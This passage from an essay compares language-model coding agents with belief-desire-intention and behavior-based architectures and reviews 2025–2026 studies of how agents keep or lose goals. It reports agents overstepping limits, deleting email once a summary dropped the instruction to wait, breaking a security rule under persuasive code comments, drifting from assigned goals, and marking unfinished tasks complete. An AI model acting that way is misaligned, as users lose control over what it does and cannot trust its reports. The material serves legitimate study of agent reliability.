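Bryson answers the objection that all this reflects human convenience. She argues that complexity is also a problem in evolution and machine learning, so whatever helps a human designer may help there as well. This is plausible for modules and for some way of ordering actions, since an animal that tried to eat and flee at once would do neither well. It is less plausible for goals that somebody can read and edit, because animals evolve without anyone inspecting their goals or assigning them new ones.

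A robot sent for cans one day and cups the next needs some record of its current order, whatever design engineers prefer. But much purposeful behavior involves no orders. Tooth, for example, reliably brought back cups when that was its only task. Engineers' convergence on separate goals would be better evidence about purpose in general if such goals also appeared in systems that evolution or training had shaped for a single fixed end, and that nobody needed to debug or redirect.

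## Where a language-model agent keeps its goals and plans

Agents built on language models come close to supplying that evidence. Training produces most of their abilities, so nobody writes their responses by hand. But training prepares them for a very wide range of tasks, and people keep giving them new ones, so they need some record of their current task.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a *token*) at a time. A *language-model agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that some of its output causes actions and the results return to it as text. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around the model that supplies the prompts, memory files, tools and loop. The model's *context* is the text available to it when it produces its next output.

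### The parts of a coding agent

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which describes the agent's parts in *How Claude Code works*. When a programmer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", the scaffold sends it to one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model can respond with a tool call, which is a request to take an action such as reading a file or running a command. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the context and queries the model again.

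OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs on a similar loop. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that a turn ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user.

Much of the context is text that the user didn't type during the session. In Claude Code, this text includes the system instructions, a project file of standing rules called CLAUDE.md, and notes the model saved in earlier sessions. The scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, whichever is less. It then adds file contents and command outputs as the model works.

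Codex resends the whole conversation with every call to the model because its makers wanted each request to be stateless. A goal therefore lasts through an hour of work only because the scaffold keeps resending it. Similarly, a layer in Brooks's architecture had to keep sending messages to stay in control of a wire.

The context has a size limit, a million tokens for some Claude models. As it fills up, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and the most important code, but it may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The scaffold then reloads the main CLAUDE.md file and, according to Anthropic, up to five of the most recently modified files the model has worked with. Rules that apply only to part of the project are summarized with the rest of the conversation.

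Codex instead replaces the old conversation with material that includes an encrypted item, which, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of what went before. An engineer could read a BDI robot's stack to find out why it was in the corridor, but nobody can read the encrypted item this way.

### A task in ten steps

Suppose a programmer who maintains a can-collecting robot types, "The log counts some cans twice. Fix it, and leave the old log files alone." The table shows an invented but plausible example of how Claude Code handles this request, using a model that keeps a written task list. Some steps involve more than one tool call.

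| Step | What happens | Texts that contain the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaffold adds the request to the context | The request |
| 2 | The model writes a task list: find the cause, fix it, run the tests | The request and the list |
| 3 | The model runs the tests. One fails, because the log shows 13 cans and the robot delivered 12 | The request and the list. The test output also gives the correct count |
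| 4 | The model finds the code that writes the log and reads it | The same |
| 5 | The model writes that the program logs each of some cans at the grasp and again at the release, and marks the first task as completed | The same, plus the model's own note about the cause |
| 6 | The context fills up, and the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary | The list and the summary, which mentions the double counting but not the old log files |
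| 7 | The model edits the program so that it logs only releases | The same as at step 6 |
| 8 | The model starts to write a script that would correct the old log files | The same as at step 6 |
| 9 | The programmer notices and types "leave the old logs alone", and the model deletes the script | The list, the summary and the new message |
| 10 | The model runs the tests, which pass, and writes a final message. The loop ends | The same as at step 9, but no further call reads them |

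At step 8, the instruction about the old logs still exists in a file on the user's computer, where Claude Code saves every message. The summary doesn't erase that file, but the model isn't reading it, so for the moment the instruction has no more effect on the model's behavior than the source code comment "collects cans" has on Connell's robot. If the programmer had put the rule in the main CLAUDE.md file, the scaffold would have reloaded it at step 6. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules there for this reason.

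According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Claude Code's developers first added a task list to keep the model on track. The model still often forgot what it had to do, so they had the scaffold insert a reminder of the goal every five turns. As models improved, the reminders began to do harm because they made models stick to the list when they should have changed course.

The developers replaced the list with a tool better suited to dividing work among several copies of a model. On newer models, both tools are now off unless someone asks for them because, according to Anthropic, these models "track multi-step work without a written todo list". The trace of such a model would still contain the goal in the request, the summary and the model's own notes.

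### The case for beliefs, desires and intentions

Some researchers who worked on agents before language models think recent work repeats earlier work. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is often just a buzzword for what the field already called AI agents. If so, the older belief-desire-intention terms should apply to these systems, and Nowaczyk (2025) applies them in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory and its record of the state of the world, desires to the goals and constraints that come from users, alerts and policies, and intentions to active plans and queued tool calls.

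In the trace, the test results and the code the model has read are beliefs, the request is a desire, and the task list is an intention. Agiollo and Omicini also think that an agent's written description of its world maps easily onto a BDI belief base (*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, 2025).

Smaller parts of Claude Code also fit the BDI architecture. When a file that the model has read changes on disk, the scaffold adds a note to the context, much as a new sensor reading joins a BDI agent's event queue. The programmer's correction at step 9 arrives in the same way, as soon as the current tool calls finish. Claude Code also has *skills*, which are sets of instructions for particular kinds of work. The model starts with a short description of each skill and gets the full text only when it uses one, so a skill is rather like a plan in a plan library, with the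 description as its trigger.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini defend the stronger claim that agents of this general kind really have beliefs and desires. The agents they discuss store sentences about what they have observed, what they are trying to achieve and what they plan to do, and a language model uses these sentences to work out the next action. On a functional view of the mind, a state is a belief or a desire because of how it functions. Beliefs respond to observation and combine with desires to produce plans and actions. If the stored sentences function in these ways, the agent has beliefs and desires.

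A language-model agent seems to meet Fodor's requirement for a separate state that represents the goal, since the request is a separate sentence in the context. The argument is most open to challenge on whether the written goal affects what the model does. A sentence in a file labeled "goals" doesn't function as a desire if the model would have acted the same way without it.

Some of the agent's purposes are also missing from the text. At step 8, the model corrected the old logs without being asked. If a real model did this, a likely reason would be a general tendency to tidy up, acquired in training. Such a tendency resembles the unstored preference for saving fuel in OASIS. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts classic agents, which run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, with agents that get much of their behavior from a trained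 network that is hard to inspect.

Rao and Georgeff thought a system might do without stored desires but had to store its intentions. Anthropic has done the opposite, keeping the request and making the written plan optional.

The BDI argument for storing intentions is that working out a decision again takes too long. But a language model processes its context at every step anyway, so working out what to do next may take little extra time. The context usually also contains some of the reasoning behind earlier decisions, so something like an intention may persist without a separate list of plans. If an agent performs well without such a list, that is evidence that it doesn't need a separate plan, but it may still need the record of its earlier reasoning.

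### Commitment that the scaffold enforces

Claude Code also has a command, `/goal`, that comes much closer to a BDI commitment strategy. The user types a condition, such as that all the tests in a certain folder pass, and the scaffold stores it. As Anthropic explains, whenever the model finishes a turn, the scaffold normally sends the condition and the conversation so far to another, usually smaller, model. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts:

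| Verdict | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|
| Not yet met | Starts another turn and gives the model the evaluator's reason as guidance |
| Met | Clears the goal and records a success |
| Impossible | Clears the goal and records a failure |

This is very close to what Rao and Georgeff called single-minded commitment. The user can also clear the goal at any time, and the scaffold clears it after certain errors that only the user can fix, such as running out of credit. If the model goes several turns without using a tool, the scaffold stops the loop but keeps the goal.

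Ordinary code enforces the commitment here. If the verdict is "not yet met", the scaffold starts another turn even if the model has output a message saying the task is finished.

The verdict itself is less reliable because the evaluator can't open files or run commands and relies on what the conversation contains. Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the model's own output can demonstrate. A BDI agent's test for success also depends on the agent's beliefs, which can be false, but its programmer can connect the test directly to a sensor.

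Codex has a `/goal` command too. In OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a goal can be active, paused, complete or limited by its budget. The model may create a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it. One example goal is to cut the delay at an online checkout to less than 120 milliseconds while still passing the correctness tests. An agent that cuts the delay from 180 milliseconds to 135 hasn't finished, and neither has one that gets below 120 but fails a test.

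OpenAI contrasts such a goal with an ordinary prompt, after which the agent does the next thing and then waits. This is close to the distinction between declarative and procedural goals in BDI systems. The same sentence can serve as both kinds of goal, since according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of a goal is both the starting prompt and the test for completion.

Code may enforce less of this than the list of states suggests. When the command appeared, Willison (2026) observed in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that it seemed to work mainly through prompts the scaffold adds at the end of a turn. OpenAI says these prompts require the model to compare the goal with concrete evidence before marking it complete. The scaffold controls when the agent may continue, but the evidence check depends on the model following the prompt.

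### An interpreter that consults a language model

Nowaczyk wants explicit rules to govern much more of the agent. On this view, a language model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but the software around it has to adopt, monitor and revise them.

Nowaczyk illustrates the idea with an imaginary agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, a component called the goal manager creates a diagnosis task. A language model then generates the hypothesis that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery's cells. It also generates a plan to get more detailed temperature maps, simulate the battery and, if the risk is high, run the vehicle at reduced power.

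Other components compare the diagnosis with known faults, check the proposed tool calls against safety rules and run the simulation. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a supervisor component authorizes the power reduction, which is reversible. If any check fails, the agent makes no change to the vehicle and alerts a person.

A full BDI interpreter could run the coding task in the same spirit. These four plans are invented, in the notation used earlier for the can robot:

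```
L1  +!log_correct    : true         <- !cause_known; !program_fixed; !tests_pass
L2  +!cause_known    : true         <- ask_model(find_cause)
L3  +!program_fixed  : cause_known  <- ask_model(write_fix); check_old_logs; apply_fix
L4  +!tests_pass     : true         <- run_tests
```

The interpreter puts L1 on the stack and posts its subgoals in order. It calls the language model for a fix only after it has stored a belief about the cause. The action check_old_logs is a small program that fails if the proposed fix would touch the old files, so the rule against touching them holds even if a summary omits it. If the check fails, L3 fails, and the interpreter looks for another plan for fixing the program.

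The drawback is that somebody has to write the plans and the check beforehand, whereas the user of Claude Code only had to type two sentences. The interpreter also cannot verify the model's diagnosis. It stores whatever the model returns, so a wrong diagnosis becomes a false belief that the rest of the system acts on.

Agiollo and Omicini report dozens of new frameworks a year that add machine learning to BDI agents. They discuss a proposal by Ricci and colleagues to use generative models at key steps of the BDI reasoning cycle to manage beliefs, goals and intentions. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) define a formal vocabulary for beliefs, desires and intentions. They tried it with language models and, in separate experiments, on a BDI reasoning platform.

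Agiollo and Omicini share Ricci's worry that designers of language-model agents increasingly treat the BDI concepts as unnecessary, and they argue that this makes reliable systems harder to engineer. They may be right where mistakes have serious consequences, as with the overheating vehicle. Anthropic's experience with the task list is a reason for caution, though, because the added structure began to hinder a better model.

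### The case for a behavior-based machine

Someone sympathetic to Brooks could describe the coding agent without mentioning intentions. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed during the task. Each call maps the current context to an output, and anything that affects the next call has to go through the scaffold. On this description, every step is a reaction to the current context, including the model's own earlier output.

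In both Herbert and the language-model agent, the result of one activity sets off another. Herbert's arm reacted to its wheels stopping. In the agent's trace, the model writes down the cause of the double counting at step 5, and at step 7 it edits the code in response to what remains of that note in the summary.

On this reading, the task list is another trace. Codex's tool for recording plans accepts a list of steps, each with a status. A comment in its source file, *plan tool.rs*, begins, "This function doesn't do anything useful." According to the rest of the comment, the tool gives the model a structured way to record its plan, which other software can display. No interpreter takes the next step from the list and carries it out.

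Much of the work also needs little memory. After an edit, the model can rerun the tests to see what is still wrong, so it doesn't have to keep track of its progress. This fits Brooks's advice to use the world as its own best model. The trouble with the reminders also fits his doubts about fixed expectations.

One part of Claude Code resembles inhibition, the subsumption architecture's way of blocking a signal at an output. In one mode, a separate classifier reviews most of the model's actions and stops risky ones from running, though the model can still produce the commands for them.

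How far this reading succeeds depends on what counts as part of the agent. Botti describes a simple reactive agent as one that acts on its current perceptions and has no memory or internal model. If the agent is just the language model, the context counts as its perception, and the description roughly fits. If the agent includes the scaffold, the context is its memory. The same question applies to the can in Herbert's gripper, but the gripper preserved only whether Herbert was holding something, whereas the context contains the whole request in words. The goal would still be represented if the context were treated as part of the world, but it would be outside the model, like the stack of blocks that Blockhead copied.

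The behavior-based reading also treats files and test results as the agent's world. Brooks wanted AI research to be based on mobile robots. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for this research, and that operating systems and databases were real environments in which to study complete agents. Experiments in software were also relatively cheap and easy. Etzioni's group at the University of Washington was developing a "softbot", or software robot, for UNIX, which had led them to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to alternate between planning and acting.

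A coding agent's surroundings have some of the features Brooks looked for in an office. Other people can change the files while the agent is working, and the agent can do lasting damage. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but it can't undo a change to a remote database.

In other ways, software is a much easier environment than an office. The agent gets the exact text of a file, while Herbert had only coarse laser images, and a program seldom fails because the model took a minute to respond. Etzioni regarded many of these physical difficulties as peripheral, whereas Brooks thought that sensing and moving were the hard part of intelligence. The success of coding agents supports Etzioni's view that software is real enough for studying goals and plans, but it does little to settle Brooks's claims about bodies.

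### Where the comparisons break down

A BDI interpreter executes its stack by rule, while a language model only reads its task list. The model can skip a task, mark an unfinished one as completed, or do something that isn't on the list, as it did at step 8.

A list can also stop matching the work it describes. Vaughan (2026), in *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In*, reports that Codex's plan tool became optional at the end of August 2026. Some developers had connected Codex to external task trackers, and the model would sometimes update the plan and sometimes the tracker, until the two disagreed. The BDI robot's stack can't diverge from the robot's activity in this way, because the interpreter uses the stack to produce that activity.

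The agent's beliefs are also less orderly than a BDI agent's. Agiollo and Omicini describe a step in the BDI cycle that keeps new beliefs from contradicting old ones. A language model has no such step for updating its context. After the edit at step 7, the context may contain both the old code and the new, and the model has to infer which is current.

However, the model relies less on prewritten plans than most BDI agents do. A dMARS agent chose among plans that a programmer had written, whereas the language model wrote its own plan at step 2. This makes the model more like Shakey's planner, though it doesn't prove that its plan will work.

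The comparison with Brooks's robots fails because the language-model agent's machinery is more general. A subsumption layer did one job, and an engineer wired it by hand. Nobody wrote rules for correcting this robot's log, and the programmer redirected the agent at step 9 by typing five words.

This flexibility is the best reason to think that the agent represents its goal explicitly. With the same weights, the model could correct the log for one programmer and translate it into French for another. Something has to differ between the two cases, as it did for the robot sent for cans on Monday and cups on Tuesday. If the rest of the context is the same at step 1, the difference is the request.

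It is harder to determine what steers the agent later. By step 7 it has a summary, a task list and perhaps some of its own notes, all of which point to the same edit. The original request may still influence every step, or it may have had its effect by step 2, after which the model responds mostly to its own output. If the task goes well, the transcript looks the same in both cases.

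## What happens when a language-model agent's goal or plan is changed, buried or removed

The two readings of the coding agent predict the same behavior when a task goes well, but different behavior when somebody tampers with the text. If the written goal controls what the agent does, changing the goal should redirect the agent, however long it has been working. If the agent mostly continues the patterns in its context, a long history should keep it on its old course even after the goal is removed.

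### Four versions of one run

Suppose an experimenter stops the coding agent at step 5, when it has just found out why the robot's log counts some cans twice. The experimenter can keep the request to fix the log or replace it with a request to translate the log's messages into French. The experimenter can also keep or delete the history, which is everything the agent has read and written since the request. This gives four possible runs:

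| | History kept | History cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Request kept | The ordinary run. Both readings predict that the agent fixes the log | If the agent still fixes the log, the request and the files are enough to work from |
| Request changed | If the agent translates the log, the request controls it. If it carries on with the fix, the history does | Both readings predict a translation. Anything else suggests inability or a habit from training |

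Only the run with a new request and an old history can distinguish the two readings, but the experimenter needs the other runs as controls. If the agent also failed to translate the log when it had no history, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the old history had any effect.

Deleting the request would be a simpler experiment, but if the agent carried on, it would be unclear why. Its notes from step 5 describe the fault it was fixing, so it might have worked out its task from them and be pursuing that goal, or it might just be continuing a pattern.

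Researchers have mostly run one or two of these versions at a time.

### Long runs under an unchanged goal

*Goal drift* occurs when an agent's conduct gradually departs from its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, the text at the start of the context, gave the agent a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news stories that favored the opposite goal, maximizing profit, but none contained an order to change goals. An agent that put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60 percent with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

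When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored 0.25 to 0.37 with emissions as the goal and 0.51 to 0.93 with profit. They drifted much less when the prompt added that this was their "one and only goal". Rewording the goal changed what the agents bought, so the written goal had some control over their behavior.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more the longer this phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell stocks it should have sold. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. A BDI interpreter avoids this failure because it removes finished subgoals from its stack.

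Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for the effect of a long history. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more of these replies the history contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, which suggests that they were imitating their past behavior. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) also reports that models copy their own earlier responses, especially in longer contexts.

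An agent that chooses well early can also keep choosing well by imitating its own earlier choices, so thirty steps of steady behavior don't show that it is still using the goal at step 30.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of them. They then gave these models a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the written goal. The history came from a single run, which may have had its own peculiarities. In a second simulation, where the agents only had to put emergency-room patients in order, most models recovered.

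An agent can also depart from its written goal because of preferences it acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and twelve programming tasks, and added code comments that argued against the rule. When the rule favored speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of the runs at first, but in all of them by the ninth task. When the rule favored security, comments in favor of speed had little effect.

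This asymmetry suggests that the model had a trained preference for security, like the tendency to tidy up in the log example. But some of the comments were presented as security reviews or mandatory company notices. An agent that believed them could reasonably conclude that its employer had changed the rule, and Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent drops an intention for that sort of reason.

### A new goal with the old history

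Menon and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the version with a new request and an old history. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps. They then changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change, and let the agent continue for 10 more steps with its history intact.

The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched. Very few agents followed a mixture of the two goals, so each reading fits some models. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes a similar failure in conversations, where models stick to their earlier reasoning after new instructions have made it obsolete.

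An agent that kept buying profitable stocks may have recovered its old goal from its earlier messages rather than copied a pattern. Those messages were still in the context and presumably discussed how to make a profit. If so, the agent was still acting on a represented goal, just not the one in the system prompt. The experimenters also applied pressure against whichever goal was current, so the incoming messages after the edit included arguments for profit too. A run with the same incoming messages but no earlier history would help separate these effects, but Menon and colleagues do not report one.

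They did test conflicts between two written goals, with no history. The system prompt asked for profit, and a user message directly after it asked for lower emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models usually followed the user message, although they had responded readily to an edited system prompt and so could evidently use it. A goal can appear in many kinds of place in a language model's context, unlike in Toto's map, and models differ in which one they give priority to.

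### The same goal with less history

Clearing an agent's history can help it recover from a mistake. *MOON* (2026) tested four navigation models that follow written directions, looking at moments when they had just moved forward. After a wrong turn, an expert at such a moment almost always turned, continuing straight in only 1.9 percent of cases. The models continued straight in 48.1 percent of cases with their history and in 10.9 percent without it.

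Replacing the history with one from a different scene barely reduced the harm, so having a long history seems to have mattered more than its contents. But on the correct route, the models with no history went straight less often than the expert, so the history was not entirely harmful.

Coding agents depend more on their history because it contains what they have read. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports failures when software deleted the results of an agent's actions before the agent could use them. One agent, Trae, got stuck in loops in dozens of runs, and another, Mini-SWE-agent, often stopped without producing a fix. Herbert could get stuck in loops for a similar reason.

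*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested whether keeping the plan would make up for losing the rest of the history. The agent, built on Llama-3.1-70B, did household tasks in a text simulation, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. It succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs with everything in its context, but in only 22.0 percent when the scaffold kept just the system prompt and the last four messages.

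Keeping the agent's written plan as well gave 20.7 percent, and occasional reminders gave 24.7 percent. Each version was run 150 times, but the surviving records were too incomplete for a proper statistical test. The large gap still suggests the agent needed its observations and past actions at least as much as its plan.

### Instructions that a summary leaves out

When a scaffold summarizes a full context, it loses some instructions much more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents, and used a language model to judge whether each user constraint was still in the next summary.

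The summaries kept about 81 percent of the constraints. They omitted 6.2 percent of those about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone, such as the old log files. The losses add up because each new summary draws on the previous one.

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, but not act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before the context was full. After the scaffold had summarized the context, the agent deleted email in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. The published counts give this comparison:

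| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Included the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Omitted the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Summaries that kept the instruction may also have been better in other ways. A cleaner comparison used the same summaries and mailbox but repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, which reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The written instruction clearly affected what the agent did. But the agent sometimes broke it when it was present, and still deleted nothing in most sessions where the summary omitted it. The request to *suggest* deletions may have been enough to make the agent wait, or the agent may have learned to be cautious in training.

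*The Missing Boundary* (2026) also found that agents stayed within their limits when a summary included those limits, but often broke them when it didn't. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes agents that stop obeying an earlier safety constraint when they resume a task. GPT-5.5 did this at a rate of 11.5 percent.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because a summary replaces the removed text with new text. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that this new text can change which questions appear settled and how cautious the agent should be.

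*Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) comes closer to removing only the goal. The scaffold of a computer-use agent keeps one record of the agent's progress and another of its goals, constraints and unfinished requirements. Hiding the second record reduced the share of tasks completed from 22.5 to 17.5 percent, a difference of only two tasks out of 40. The average score for partial completion also fell, from 56 to 44 percent. The agent made about as many calls as before, so it kept working but accomplished less.

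### Do agents follow their own plans?

A plan in the context may also have little effect on what an agent does. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three models to write a plan and then carry out the task one action at a time, with the plan in view. A checking program looked for the planned steps in the right order and allowed extra actions between them. The ranges below cover the three models:

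| Task | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 12–25% |
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Web tasks in Mind2Web | 28–45% |
| Web tasks in WebArena | 42–68% |

On the household tasks, Gemma 4 kept to 92 percent of its plans with fewer than four steps, but only 5 percent of those with six or seven. This is partly because a run fails the check if it misses even one step, and a longer plan has more steps to miss.

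An agent that abandons a bad plan is doing what Bratman's filter override was meant to allow, so a low score for following a plan is not always a fault. However, Oota and colleagues found that when ordinary code made the agent follow the structure of its plan, success rose from 48 to 92 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software repair. The program that did best on the household tasks tries several plans and keeps the best result, so following a plan more faithfully may explain only part of the gain.

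Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, changed the plan instead. They collected 21,120 runs in which four models repaired software, normally with instructions to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and check the patch. When they removed these instructions, Devstral-small still went through most of these stages and GPT-5 mini went through many of them, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it. All four models fixed fewer bugs, though Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed only slightly fewer.

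So the models' trained habits already included part of the plan. Those habits could also override a written plan. When the plan said to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch. Overall, leaving one stage out of the plan did more harm than removing the whole plan, which suggests that a bad plan can stop a model from following habits that would have worked better. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because in some versions it failed hundreds of tasks by writing commands in the wrong format.

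Repeating the plan every five steps improved results for all four models. Similar reminders in Claude Code had begun to hinder better models, so their value probably depends on the model. It also depends on what the agent needs reminding of. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), by Renor, a coding agent built on a small Gemma 4 model solved 47 of 98 tasks when the scaffold repeated the agent's latest finding and 48 when it didn't. Running the same task again changed the outcome about one time in five, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect or appear to find one that doesn't exist.

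Mehta and Datta measured how a stated plan affects a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange in which the agent had stated its plan, then compared the activations. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 just before the second. This drop doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan, because the agent's later messages could repeat parts of it even in the version without the original exchange. In a smaller test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time instead.

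### Ability and effort

An agent can fail at a task because it cannot do it or because the goal has too little influence on how it uses its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's score with what it could have achieved:

```
                         actual score − random score
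goal-directedness  =  ----------------------------------
                      score at full ability − random score
```

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Measurements of the blocks were noisy, so measuring each one several times helped. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights equally well while doing the tower task.

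Suppose random towers average 15 cm, towers built at full ability would average 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.4 cm. The model gains 1.4 cm over random out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.7.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat, and context length did not explain the shortfall.

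The method assumes that models perform as well as they can on small tasks. It also cannot identify what competed with the stated goal. For example, developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, which would make the models more likely to stop measuring.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioral tests with measurements of activations. They asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

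They also trained small networks called probes to read the model's activations. The probes could locate the goal square to within about two squares on average and reconstruct a rough map of the grid. On average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on this map. Many of its mistakes therefore looked like errors about the grid rather than neglect of the goal.

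A model may not use all the information a probe can read from its activations. Arghal and colleagues changed the model's activations to correspond to a different position of the agent or the goal, but this affected its moves only when they changed all the layers at once. The prompt also contained the position of the goal square, so finding that position in the activations shows that the model encodes a written goal, not that it has an unwritten one.

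### Plans that never appear in the text

There is separate evidence that a network can represent a plan before writing any of it down. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude chose rhyme words in advance when writing verse. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the model can choose "night" before it writes the second line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal representation of the rhyme changed the word it wrote, in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of similar planning in 23 open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where altering that representation changes the output. Only the second kind shows that the model uses the plan. An agent with no task list might therefore still have a plan. But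 a line of verse is short. A plan for an hour of programming would have to last through many calls to the model, or the model would have to work it out again from the context.

### Applying the four tests

The four tests for a represented goal were persistence, choice of means, retargeting and shortfall. A written request passes the persistence test as long as the scaffold keeps supplying it. In the inbox experiment, for example, the instruction to wait lost much of its effect when the summary omitted it.

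The easiest test for these agents is choosing the means to reach a goal. The grid agent always fetched the key when it needed one to reach the goal square and usually left it alone otherwise. The coding agents also found different ways to repair software after Liu and colleagues removed the agents' plan.

GPT-5.1 changed course when the experimenters edited its goal, but Qwen3-235B did not, at least after 15 steps of pursuing the old one. A written goal can apparently lose some of its control over an agent as the agent's history grows, whereas a thermostat's dial works equally well after a year at the same setting. This effect seems weaker in some newer models, and the models in the reversal experiment all date from 2025.

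The results show that a language model can register in writing that it has fallen short without correcting the failure. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that its measurements were inadequate and still used them. In Menon and colleagues' simulation, some models correctly identified the goal they should return to but failed to sell the stocks they had bought for the old one. A thermostat cannot make this mistake, because the same switch registers the shortfall and corrects it.

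The main uncertainty is still whether an agent that ignores a new goal is pursuing the old one or only repeating itself. An experimenter could find out by changing the market as well as the goal. Suppose the agent has spent 15 steps buying oil stocks because they were the most profitable. The experimenter replaces the profit goal with another, then makes oil stocks lose money while shipping stocks rise. An agent that has recovered the old goal from its history should start buying shipping stocks, while one that is copying its past purchases should keep buying oil stocks.
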